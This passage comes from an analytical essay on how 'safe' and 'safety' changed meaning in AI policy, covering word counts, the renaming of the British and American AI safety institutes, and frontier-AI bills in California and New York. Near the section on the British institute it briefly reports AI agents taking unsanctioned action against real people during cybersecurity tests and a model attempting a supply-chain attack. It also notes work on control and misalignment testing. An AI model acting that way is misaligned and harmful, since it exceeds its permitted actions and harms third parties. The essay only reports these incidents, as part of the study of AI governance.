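Politicians have connected the two uses of "safe". Lummis claimed that legal predictability would make AI safer. The Texas Legislature, in an analysis of its bill, promised to encourage "the safe advancement of AI technology" through provisions including the sandbox. Both were claiming that legal protection would lead to safer products, which does not give "safe" a new meaning even if the claim is wrong.

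The call for "safe testing" in Executive Order 13859 is harder to interpret, because a company could read it as testing without legal risk. Earlier drafts of the order would support that reading if they showed that officials had replaced a phrase about liability with the word "safe". Letters in which companies asked for "safe testing" and then described a waiver would also support it.

A stronger sign of influence would be a law under which a certified system counts as "safe" for all legal purposes, even if it later harms a patient. Court rulings could have the same effect if judges began to treat a safe harbor's conditions as the definition of a safe product. The 2025 version of SB 813 came closest, because the same certificate would have both attested to a product's safety and protected its maker. But the bill allowed for the possibility that a certified product could be unsafe, since it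 let the attorney general withdraw a certifier's designation if a product it had certified caused significant harm.

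## Whether the change in meaning can be measured

A program that counts the word "safe" in the RISE Act will also count every "safe harbor" unless the researcher excludes the phrase. Such choices of method partly explain why the five accounts disagree. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh counted research papers, Kraus compared statements by the G7, and Guo and Zhang measured which words appear near "safety". Fearnley and Habli did not count anything. All of them could have read their material correctly and still reached different conclusions.

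### Choices to make before counting

The choice of documents affects the answer. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) leaves out 11 national strategies that are not in English. This restriction is practical, but it favors governments that write in English or translate into it. In strategies translated from Chinese or German, the translator has already chosen between "safe" and "secure".

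Researchers must also decide which word forms to include. A search for "safe" as a whole word misses "safety", "unsafe" and "safeguard", while a search for any word containing "safe" also picks up Colorado's "safety clause".

Longer documents tend to have higher raw word counts for any given term. *Strategic AI Governance* (Tjondronegoro, 2024) compares national strategies that include China's, at 28 pages, and France's, at 154. If both governments used "safety" once a page, the French total would be five and a half times as high. A rate per 1,000 words corrects for this. Another option is the percentage of each year's strategies that mention a theme, but in a year with only four new strategies, one document changes that figure by 25 percentage points.

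The hardest choice is how to assign a meaning to each use of "safe". *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in thirteen African countries and the African Union, considered automated methods such as topic modeling but did not use them. It codes the documents for "proximate safety", "structural safety" or little engagement with either. Because these labels describe what a document is about, they cannot show whether its drafters used "safe" in different senses in different passages.

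### Counting the Bletchley Declaration

The summit declarations are short enough for a reader to count the words by hand. The figures below come from the text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* that the UK government updated on February 13, 2025. They cover whole words only and exclude the title and the list of countries, which leaves about 1,130 words.

| Word | Uses | Per 1,000 words |
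|---|---|---|
| safe | 3 | 2.7 |
| safety | 12 | 10.6 |
| secure | 0 | 0 |
| security | 1 | 0.9 |

The declaration uses "security" as a separate word only once, in "food security", which has nothing to do with attackers. It also mentions "cybersecurity", but a whole-word search for "security" does not find it.

Together, "safe" and "safety" appear about 13 times per 1,000 words. Neither word appears in the New Delhi declaration of 2026, though "secure" and "security" both do. On a graph, it would look as if the idea of safety had collapsed and the idea of security had risen.

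Sorting the 15 uses by meaning is less certain. Suppose two careful readers, Ruth and Omar, each try it. Ruth reads every sentence with the paragraphs around it, while Omar assigns a meaning only if the sentence itself names the harm.

| Meaning | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic sense | 8 | 0 |
| No particular harm named | 6 | 14 |
| Name of an event ("AI Safety Summits") | 1 | 1 |
| Engineering, security or social-harm sense, or safe harbor | 0 | 0 |

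Ruth and Omar disagree about a sentence on frontier AI, in which the governments wrote that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems". Ruth classifies this use of "safety" as catastrophic because, three paragraphs earlier, the governments warned of catastrophic harm from such systems. Omar points out that the sentence mentions neither mass casualties nor loss of control.

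Researchers often report agreement between readers with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Ruth and Omar agree on 7 of 15 uses, or 0.467. Given how often each chose each label, they would agree on about 0.378 of them by chance. Kappa is therefore about 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

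They could agree almost perfectly by adopting either rule in advance, but the choice of rule would decide the result. Under Ruth's rule, more than half of the uses support the claim that safety came to mean preventing catastrophe, while none do under Omar's.

In one place, the governments list "safety" beside fairness, bias mitigation and privacy. A reader could also assign that use to the engineering sense, because the social harms are listed separately. Another reader could assign some of the frontier uses to the security sense, because the governments were worried about deliberate misuse. Ruth's reading seems better, because people do not normally write sentences to be read alone. But it requires more judgment, and two people who both read in context could still disagree about where a context ends.

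The Seoul and Paris declarations are also difficult to sort. The Seoul leaders listed safety with innovation and inclusivity, and the Paris signatories put "safe" in a string of adjectives, but neither list indicates which harm is meant. Any scheme for sorting such texts needs a category for unspecified uses, and that category may be the largest.

### Genre and signatories

A fall from 13 uses per 1,000 words to none does not show that any government changed its mind. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, and India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. Delegates at a meeting about safety will write the word more often.

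A change in what a government writes about can look like a change in how it uses the word "safe". Suppose a government always uses "safe" and "safety" 13 times per 1,000 words when it writes about dangers and once per 1,000 when it writes about growth. In 2023 it publishes three statements on dangers and one on growth, and in 2025 one on dangers and three on growth, all of the same length. Its average falls from 10 per 1,000 words to 4. The change of subject may matter a great deal, but the government still uses the words as it did before. The G7's 2025 statement on prosperity raises the same problem.

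The signatories also changed. China signed at Bletchley and Paris but not at Seoul, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes. The United States and Britain signed at Seoul but not in Paris, and all three endorsed the New Delhi text. Every comparison between consecutive declarations therefore involves a change of signatories as well as a change of host and subject.

### Comparing versions of one document

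Comparing successive versions of the same document avoids most of these problems, because the office, readers and purpose stay roughly the same. A researcher can line up two versions, mark each sentence as kept, changed, deleted or added, and classify the uses of "safe" in all but the kept sentences.

Sentences kept from earlier versions need to be analyzed separately from new ones. Officials who reprint a paragraph may still agree with it, or they may not have read it closely. A count of the whole document weights reprinted and new text equally, which would make the meaning of "safe" look more stable than it is in the OECD principles and the American research plan.

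Drafts of the same document are even better to compare, because only weeks or months separate them. *GPS-Bench*, a public dataset, holds the full text of 984 laws and other AI governance documents and lists a draft separately from the text it became. A change from "safe" to "secure" between a draft and its later version is much stronger evidence of a deliberate choice than the same change between declarations from different summits.

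This method leaves little to count because few governments have revised an AI document more than once. Those that revise most carefully may not be typical.

### Sorting 883 documents by machine

Automated sorting can handle far more text than sorting by hand. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) tried it on 883 documents from the AGORA archive, all from American public bodies ranging from Congress to local governments. AGORA's entries include full text, summaries and thematic tags, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*.

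The researchers scored documents on five subjects: antitrust, industrial policy, civil and human rights, national security, and "safety and security". They built and checked the method on 91 policies chosen with the help of expert interviews, in these steps:

1. They wrote 31 detailed criteria, such as requirements for testing or export controls, and gave each a weight within its subject.
2. They cut each document into pieces of 200 words, each overlapping the next by 50.
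3. A language model turned every piece and every criterion into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings got similar lists.
4. For each criterion, they kept the score of the piece that matched it best.

The method worked reasonably well on the 91 policies. For 73 of them, or 80 percent, the highest-scoring subject was the one under which the researchers had filed the document. Most of the mismatches were among the 20 policies filed under safety and security. Although the researchers had chosen these as models of that subject, on average they scored slightly higher on national security (54.7) than on safety and security (53.3).

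The researchers compared their model with two commercial ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, on the 883 documents. The three models put similar numbers of documents under antitrust, industrial policy and civil rights. They differed mainly in whether they labeled a document "safety and security" or "national security".

The criteria are part of the cause. Both subjects include cybersecurity, but protection from foreign states counts toward national security, while ordinary weaknesses in a system count toward safety and security. A bill that requires a power company to secure its AI, but does not mention who might attack it, fits both. The researchers see this overlap as a finding about the laws, and they are probably right that many laws serve both purposes. Even so, a label based on the higher of two nearly equal scores carries little information.

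Sorting American documents by year might show national security overtaking safety, which would support the claim that security replaced safety. But that result could depend on which model did the sorting. A fairer test would report both scores for every document and check whether the trend holds with a different model.

The categories are also poorly suited to testing the claim that the meaning of "safety" widened. Carvão and colleagues put bias under civil and human rights, so a document that called discrimination a safety problem would probably score high there, and the method could miss the best evidence of widening. The method also does not look for the word "safe". It does not distinguish a provision that requires testing from one that grants an exemption from it, so an exemption could score as high as a requirement.

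In one example from the Tech Policy Press article *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok about a Biden-era rule on which countries could get access to the most powerful American AI systems. All three labeled it a national security document. When given a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified cybersecurity safeguards and audit mechanisms, while Grok's answer still focused mainly on export controls. Across the dataset, Grok put more than 70 percent of its weight on a single subject in nearly two-thirds of cases.

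The researchers caution that an update can change a model's behavior. This is a serious problem for a study of change over time, because if one version sorts the documents from 2019 and a newer version sorts those from 2026, an apparent change in meaning may come from the software. The remedy is to sort all the documents with one fixed version, in random order and with the dates removed.

Human checks are also essential, and they need to cover many documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a project that compared five language models with six human reviewers before choosing a model to sort more than 950 AGORA documents. The comparison covered only six documents, which is enough to reject a bad model but too few to estimate how often a good one makes mistakes on borderline cases.

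MIT's *Risk Subdomain* page, which sorts AGORA's documents by type of risk, gives a different picture of the archive. Attacks on AI systems, governance failure and lack of robustness are among the most common risks. This makes the security and engineering senses of "safe" look prominent, but the page measures which risks the documents cover, regardless of the words used for them.

### Did companies lead?

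Governments may have taken their use of "safe" from the companies they were trying to regulate. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) provides some of the evidence needed to test this. It counts ethics-related terms by year in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, and in a smaller set of research publications, grouping "safe", "safety" and "safely" together.

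| Word on OpenAI's website | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2024 ÷ 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safety, safely | 64 | 384 | 687 | 10.7 |
| risk | 45 | 203 | 386 | 8.6 |
| policy | 20 | 92 | 122 | 6.1 |
| alignment | 57 | 37 | 40 | 0.7 |

Wilfley and colleagues' table shows a sixfold rise in "safety" in the first year and a nearly elevenfold rise over two years, though they describe the rise as fivefold.

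These are raw counts, however, and OpenAI may have published more text. In the table's other rows, "policy" rose sixfold over the same two years, so the "safe" group less than doubled relative to "policy". But "alignment" became less frequent, so a greater volume of text cannot have raised every word's count equally. OpenAI probably did come to write about safety more, but by a smaller factor than the raw counts suggest.

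The word "policy" also shows why counting is not enough. It appeared 143 times in 2017 and 122 times in 2024, but its meaning changed. In 2017 OpenAI was mostly writing about reinforcement learning, in which a "policy" is the rule a system follows to choose its actions. By 2024 the word more often meant rules for users and governments. The use of "safety" changed in a similar way. The "safe" group rose from 30 uses in 2018 to 121 in 2019, when OpenAI released a set of software environments called Safety Gym. By 2023 and 2024, "safety" often appeared in phrases about risk and committees.

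Wilfley and colleagues did not study governments, so their figures cannot show whether OpenAI or governments changed first. The largest relative jump came in 2023, the year of Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit, but yearly totals cannot show the sequence of events within that year. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 could also have pushed both in the same direction at once.

Other evidence is mixed on whether governments took their usage from companies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* reports that the safety commitments at Seoul drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. In that case, company usage came first and governments endorsed it. But the White House was writing about "AI safety" in October 2016, when OpenAI was less than a year old and used "safe" and its variants on its website only 13 times all year. Even then, the White House's usage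 was not independent of OpenAI's, because it took its example of a cleaning robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of whose authors worked at OpenAI.

Governments did not learn the word "safety" from OpenAI, although they may well have learned the narrower phrase "safety framework" from companies. Phrases whose first use can be dated are better evidence of influence than the word "safety". If a phrase appears in a company's submission to a government and then in the next draft of an official text, it is fairly clear that the company influenced the government.

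### Data that would settle the matter

A convincing study would collect every AI document that a fixed list of offices has published since 2016, including drafts. At least two people who did not know a document's date or author would label the meaning of each use of "safe" and "safety". They would work in the original language and exclude idioms and names such as "AI Safety Summit".

Researchers would need to label about 390 uses from each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in one sense from 45 to 55 percent of all uses. Each period would therefore require 26 documents the size of the Bletchley Declaration, at 15 uses each. The real number would be higher, because drafters copy from one another and copied sentences are not independent evidence. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*, found that American AI bills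 often borrow and refine each other's language.

With the office recorded for every use, researchers could separate a change in meaning from a change in who was writing:

total change = Σ (average share × change in usage) + Σ (average usage × change in share)

Suppose a transport regulator uses "safe" in the catastrophic sense 10 percent of the time in 2019 and 20 percent in 2024, while a security agency does so 60 percent of the time in both years. Over the same period, the regulator's share of all uses of "safe" falls from 80 to 40 percent, and the agency's rises from 20 to 60 percent. The catastrophic sense then grows from 20 to 44 percent of all uses, a rise of 24 points. Of those, 6 points come from the regulator using that sense more often, and 18 come from the shift in share from the regulator to the agency.

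If the core meaning of "safe" held, almost none of the measured change should come from new usage. If the meaning widened or narrowed, much of the change should come from new usage, and the social-harm or catastrophic sense should become more common as a result. If governments never shared a meaning, their usage should differ from the start and stay different.

Testing the claim that "security" replaced "safety" requires searching by hazard instead of by word. For example, a researcher could find every passage about AI and biological weapons and record whether officials called the problem one of safety, security or both. Biden's 2023 order placed that hazard under safe and reliable AI, and the 2025 AI Action Plan placed it under national security. Two documents from rival administrations are too few to show a trend, but a few hundred passages from the same agencies over ten years would show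 whether officials had relabeled the same concern.

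## Whether new names changed what the institutes did

Since 2023, several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain and the United States have since dropped "safety" from the names of theirs. If the word mattered, the institutes' remit, staff, funding or output should have changed with the name.

This test is hard because a minister who renames an institute usually wants to give it new orders too, and often does so soon after an election. But in both countries a new government ran the institute for several months under its old name, and in 2026 the American institute got another name under the same administration.

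### Britain drops "safety"

A Conservative government founded Britain's AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It used "safety" broadly at first, and the founding list that Fearnley and Habli cite included bias and influence on democracy. Labour initially kept both the institute and its name after winning the July 2024 general election. On February 14, 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris, technology secretary Peter Kyle announced that the institute would become the AI Security Institute.

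Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He added that the team's work didn't focus on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias.

On the same day, Kyle wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. In the letter, he turned the description into a rule for the future, saying that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech" (Kyle, 2025). If the staff had already been doing much work on bias, this was an instruction to stop; otherwise, the new name just described their work more accurately.

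Kyle left those subjects to other programs in his department. One of them, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, helps develop remedies for bias and discrimination. The government still paid for work on bias, but no longer assigned it to the people who test models before release.

He also gave the institute a new criminal misuse team, which would study crime and security with the Home Office, and a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had released them openly.

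Kyle used "security" to cover more than protection from attackers. He included the sexual abuse of children, which belongs to the social-harm sense of "safe". He also cited a warning in the *International AI Safety Report* that risks might come "from the models themselves", with no malicious user involved, which is close to the catastrophic sense. He ruled out less than the change of name suggests, mainly bias and speech, the subjects that had made American conservatives distrust "AI safety".

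### What the British institute published

Both names shorten to AISI, and the institute has kept the same blog. AISI lists 25 posts from the year before the renaming and 72 from the 20 months after it, a rise from about two a month to three and a half. But the institute was young and growing, and its technical team had only just passed 30 researchers in May 2024, so it would probably have published more under any name. The mix of posts is better evidence of whether the renaming changed its work.

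| Blog posts | February 2024 to February 2025 | March 2025 to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25 | 72 |
| "Safety" in the title | 6 | 4 |
| "Security" in the title | 0 | 3 |
| Labeled "Safety Cases" | 3 | 0 |
| Labeled "Control" | 0 | 4 |
| Labeled "Red Team" | 1 | 12 |
| Labeled "Human Influence" | 1 | 4 |
| No label | 3 | 24 |

The word "safety" appeared in about a quarter of the earlier titles and one in 18 of the later ones, but "security" rarely replaced it. Most of the later titles name a particular subject, such as cyber capabilities or data poisoning, much as ISO/IEC Guide 51 recommends.

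The label "Safety Cases" last appears on February 10, 2025, four days before Kyle's announcement. The institute seems to have dropped the label because of the new name, but it continued the work. A May 2025 post labeled "Red Team" presents an example safety case for safeguards against misuse. A third of the later posts have no label, so the figures for individual labels are rough.

None of the 97 titles and short summaries mentions bias or discrimination, before or after the renaming. That supports Kyle's claim about what the staff had "always" done, though a longer post could easily include a small study of bias that its one-line summary doesn't mention. The founders had planned to cover the subject, but by 2025 there was little public work on it that the renaming could have ended.

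After the name change, the staff continued to study AI's influence on democracy, an item on the founding list, despite his remarks on free speech. In September 2025 they published a study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, and that December the journal *Science* published their experiments on how AI persuades people. In 2026 they also wrote about models that flatter their users and about whether chatbots admit to being AI.

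The institute's work on crime is the addition that best fits the date of the renaming. It wrote about future AI-enabled crimes in mid-2025 and about AI-generated images of child sexual abuse that December. In early 2026 it published a method for measuring how much models help with fraud and cybercrime. All of this work followed from Kyle's decision to create a team, which he could have made without renaming the institute.

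The institute also expanded its research on alignment and on control, which means containing models that pursue goals nobody intended. In November 2025 it reported testing three of Anthropic's Claude models for misalignment. Its grant program, the Alignment Project, announced 60 funded projects in February 2026. By then, contributions from partners had brought its total funding to £27 million.

A strict reading of "security" would have left much of this out, because a model can be misaligned without any human attacker being involved. The institute had already planned safety cases on loss of control in August 2024, under its old name. In 2026, during one of the institute's routine cybersecurity tests, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. That October the institute published an investigation of why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain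 attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on.

### The American institute's second name

The US AI Safety Institute was part of NIST and worked closely with the British one. In late 2024 the two jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

Trump's second administration took over in January 2025 and kept the AI Safety Institute's name for more than four months. At an awards ceremony on May 27, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the kind of body he had in mind. He said companies would want somewhere to go and ask "Is this a safe model?" (quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*), and he promised not to regulate them.

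Two days later, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a planned name that still contained "safety". According to one of its sources, an early draft of the press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. Less than a week later, on June 3, Lutnick announced a name without the word, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nobody is likely to have redesigned the institute in that time, so the episode is good evidence that the name was chosen separately from the work.

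Lutnick gave a political explanation for the new name. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes him complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promising that innovators would no longer be limited by such standards. In the same announcement, he said the center would keep AI systems secure. Carvao (2025), a Harvard researcher, found the language somewhat contradictory and thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". MacKenzie was more hopeful in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published on the site of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and described "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

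The mission text supports Carvao more than MacKenzie. According to the Commerce Department's announcement, as reprinted by the innovation-policy group SSTI, the center is industry's main point of contact for testing, develops guidelines on the security of AI systems, and makes voluntary agreements with developers. It also has to evaluate foreign models and defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. That last duty is trade diplomacy, which would seem out of place in a safety institute.

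The center's evaluations are supposed to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The mission text does not mention bias, civil rights, or the loss of human control. The word "demonstrable" was probably meant to discourage work on more speculative dangers.

### The American center's work and money

The published evaluations also changed. They had covered American models under the old name, but after the renaming NIST mainly publicized evaluations of Chinese models: several from DeepSeek in 2025, then DeepSeek V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 (evaluated jointly with the British institute) in 2026.

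American models still get tested, but less publicly. In May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on testing and research. Edwards (2026) ties the agreements to national security in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The tests take place before and after release. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the agreements build on earlier partnerships that the center had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives.

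In March 2026, the center's chief of staff presented its five focus areas: AI adoption at home, conditions abroad that favor American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026). A reader might not guess from this list that the center began as a safety institute.

The center's funding seems to have changed much less than its purpose. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* puts its operating money at $10 million for 2026, the same as in 2024 and 2025. That figure should be treated with some caution because Granted AI is a commercial site. The think tank IFP gives $15 million, which it considers far too little. Neither figure suggests that the new name raised or cut the center's funding much.

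At a congressional hearing in January 2026, covered by FedScoop, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" and that experts in testing could easily earn more at private companies. In June the Republican senator Ted Budd argued in a letter to the administration about the center (*CAISI Letter*, 2026) that the ability to evaluate frontier AI will only become more important. A name without "safety" may have made it easier for Republicans to support the center, but it did not solve the problem of pay.

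### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. By February 2026 its name had changed to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The network's old name no longer fitted two of its leading members, though Australia still had an AI Safety Institute when Britain's institute agreed to work more closely with it in May 2026. The new name describes what the members do without specifying which harms they want to prevent. An institute that tests whether AI models help people make bioweapons and one that tests models for political content can both call their work measurement, so governments can belong without agreeing on what "safety" means.

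The network's published work since then has been about evaluation methods. In February 2026 it listed key practices and open questions in evaluation, and in July its members met in Seoul to continue that work. But the members' interest in methods may well predate the new name, since an international exercise in July 2025 had already aimed to improve how AI agents are tested, using fraud and leaks of sensitive information as examples.

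### "Super intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, the day he signed the accord with six AI companies, Trump also issued an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that gave federal agencies a new name for AI, "Super Intelligence" or "SI". He had tried out the term in a speech at the UN and then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence".

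The executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence" did not change its legal meaning. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the order uses the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set. A spam filter therefore counts as super intelligence under the order. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their old wording.

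The order is the clearest test in this history of a name's effect, because the president, the commerce secretary and the statute were the same before and after it.

NIST changed the title of its main AI page within a day. Its testing center got a third name, which appears in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The mission text opens with the same words as the earlier version in NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, except that "SI systems" replaces "AI systems".

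The center's work continued under the new name. It asked for comments by February 22, 2027, on a draft about evaluating "SI-driven uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. It also published practices for responding to incidents during training and testing. Incident response was a fairly new subject, but the summer's incidents explain its addition better than the new name does.

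Elsewhere the order mostly led to changes in wording. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes top NASA officials pushing staff to speed up changes to communications and digital systems. The government's AI.gov site used "AI" 45 times on October 2 and not at all by October 29, according to the tracking site behind *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026). The change was uneven. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that half of the 12 research projects in one Energy Department announcement still had "AI" in their names.

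The term causes more trouble outside the agencies, because AI companies already generally used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people at nearly everything. Some experts therefore consider the official term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026). Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed to ban superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026), which under the order's definition would include spam filters.

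California's governor told state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would keep using it too, except for a model close to what the industry calls superintelligence.

A renaming could still change what the law covers. The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until November 28, to send the president a legal definition of super intelligence and advise whether it should replace the statutory definition of AI. Giella, writing eight days after that deadline, still gave the new term the old definition. There may be a proposal that the White House has not published. If Congress adopted a definition that covered only the most capable systems, laws that now apply to AI in general might stop applying to ordinary programs. Wiley's lawyers expect a new definition to affect several statutes, including the one that authorizes NIST's work on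 AI standards.

The order also makes "safe" harder to trace. The White House fact sheet on the order refers to the previous administration's "SI policies", although no official in that administration used the term. Researchers looking for "AI safety" in federal documents from late 2026 on will have to search for "SI safety", or the subject will seem to disappear.

### The name or the government?

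In the United States, the change of government affected the institute before its name changed. Axios reported that the AI Safety Institute, still under its original name, was left out of the Paris summit in February 2025. Its later focus on Chinese models and opposition to foreign regulation also matches what Trump's officials wanted across AI policy. When the same officials renamed it again in 2026, the visible part of its mission did not change in the following two months. That is a short time, but it is hard to find any of the institute's work that changed because of the name alone.

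It is less clear whether the new name changed the British institute's work. For its first seven months in office, the Labour government let the institute carry on with joint model tests and safety cases, so the change of government had no immediate visible effect. The criminal misuse team and the rule about bias both came with the new name. Kyle may also have wanted to please Washington, where "safety" had just become unwelcome. His letter and statement don't mention that motive, and the timing alone can't prove it.

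The alignment grants, the studies of voters, and the continuing joint tests with the Americans support the view that the renaming was cosmetic. There is less evidence that it determined which harms the institute would stop studying, partly because projects that nobody proposes don't appear in a list of publications.

Suppose a scientist at the British institute wants to test whether unreleased models give worse medical advice to patients from some ethnic groups. In 2023 she could have cited the founding list, which put biased outputs under safety. Now she would have to present the problem as a security risk or pass it to a program that doesn't test unreleased models, and she might well choose an easier project. The new name would discourage her, but so would Kyle's letter, even if the institute had kept its old name.

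## Whether the wording changed which laws were adopted

A bill's title could decide whether it becomes law by winning or losing the support of legislators whose votes it needs, or of the governor or president who usually has to sign it. A minister has more freedom with an institute and can rename it and give it new orders on the same day.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence that wording changed which laws were adopted would be two bills with nearly the same duties but different titles, one of which became law while the other failed. Records of negotiations in which one side gave up the word "safety" in return for something else would also help. If an agency or court had to decide what "safety" covers before it could apply a law, the word would have an effect whatever the drafters intended.

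Other factors, such as an election, lobbying, competition with other states or China, and more capable models, could always explain which laws were adopted. In Washington, these are hard to separate from the effect of the wording, because the suspicion of "AI safety" that Kraus describes among some Republicans coincided with a change of president. The effect of wording is easier to study in California and New York, since Democrats governed both states throughout.

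### Three bills, four texts

State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote both of the California bills. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, required developers, before training a model, to have a written "safety and security protocol" and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, they had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", and they could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of one. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and a senior officer would sign a statement about it.

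The second bill, SB 53, is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must also follow the framework, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The state cannot use the act to stop a release.

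New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act, in June 2025. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) then replaced nearly all of it.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main word in the name | "Safe and Secure" | "Transparency" | "Safety" | "Safety" |
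| Main threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing per model | 10^26 operations; most duties need $500 million in yearly revenue | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Same as SB 53 |
| Size of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
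| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the model's training computing, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outcome | Vetoed September 2024 | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025 on condition of amendment | Signed March 2026, in force January 1, 2027 |

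The texts differ widely in their penalties. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, and up to $30 million for a later one, the same figures as in the first RAISE Act. For a model that cost $1 billion, the SB 1047 fines could have reached $100 million and $300 million. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million whatever the model cost, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company just large enough to face the main duties.

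### Why California's two bills prove little

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which had "Safe" in its title, on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53, which had "Transparency" in its title, exactly a year later. SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, compulsory audits and ban on risky releases, and it set much lower penalties. Those changes alone could easily explain why he preferred it.

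Newsom's own explanation did not concern the word either. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give people a "false sense of security" about smaller ones, and that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and cited the US AI Safety Institute's work with approval.

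This explanation is not entirely convincing, because SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test, so it concentrates on big companies at least as much as SB 1047 did. Something other than the threshold must have made SB 53 acceptable, most likely its lighter duties.

Evidence of industry pressure supports the same conclusion. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* recalls that the 2024 bill worried prominent California politicians, including Nancy Pelosi, who did not want to antagonize technology companies. The state's Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom for the veto. It called efforts to promote AI safety "critical" but objected that this bill would stifle innovation.

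Newsom had also asked a group of experts for a report. They finished it in June 2025 and recommended transparency requirements and whistleblower protections. A simple explanation for SB 53's title, then, is that most of the act is about publishing and reporting. After the veto, Wiener had complained in a statement from his office that nobody could enforce the companies' voluntary commitments. SB 53 partly addresses that complaint, since a large developer can now be fined for breaking its own framework.

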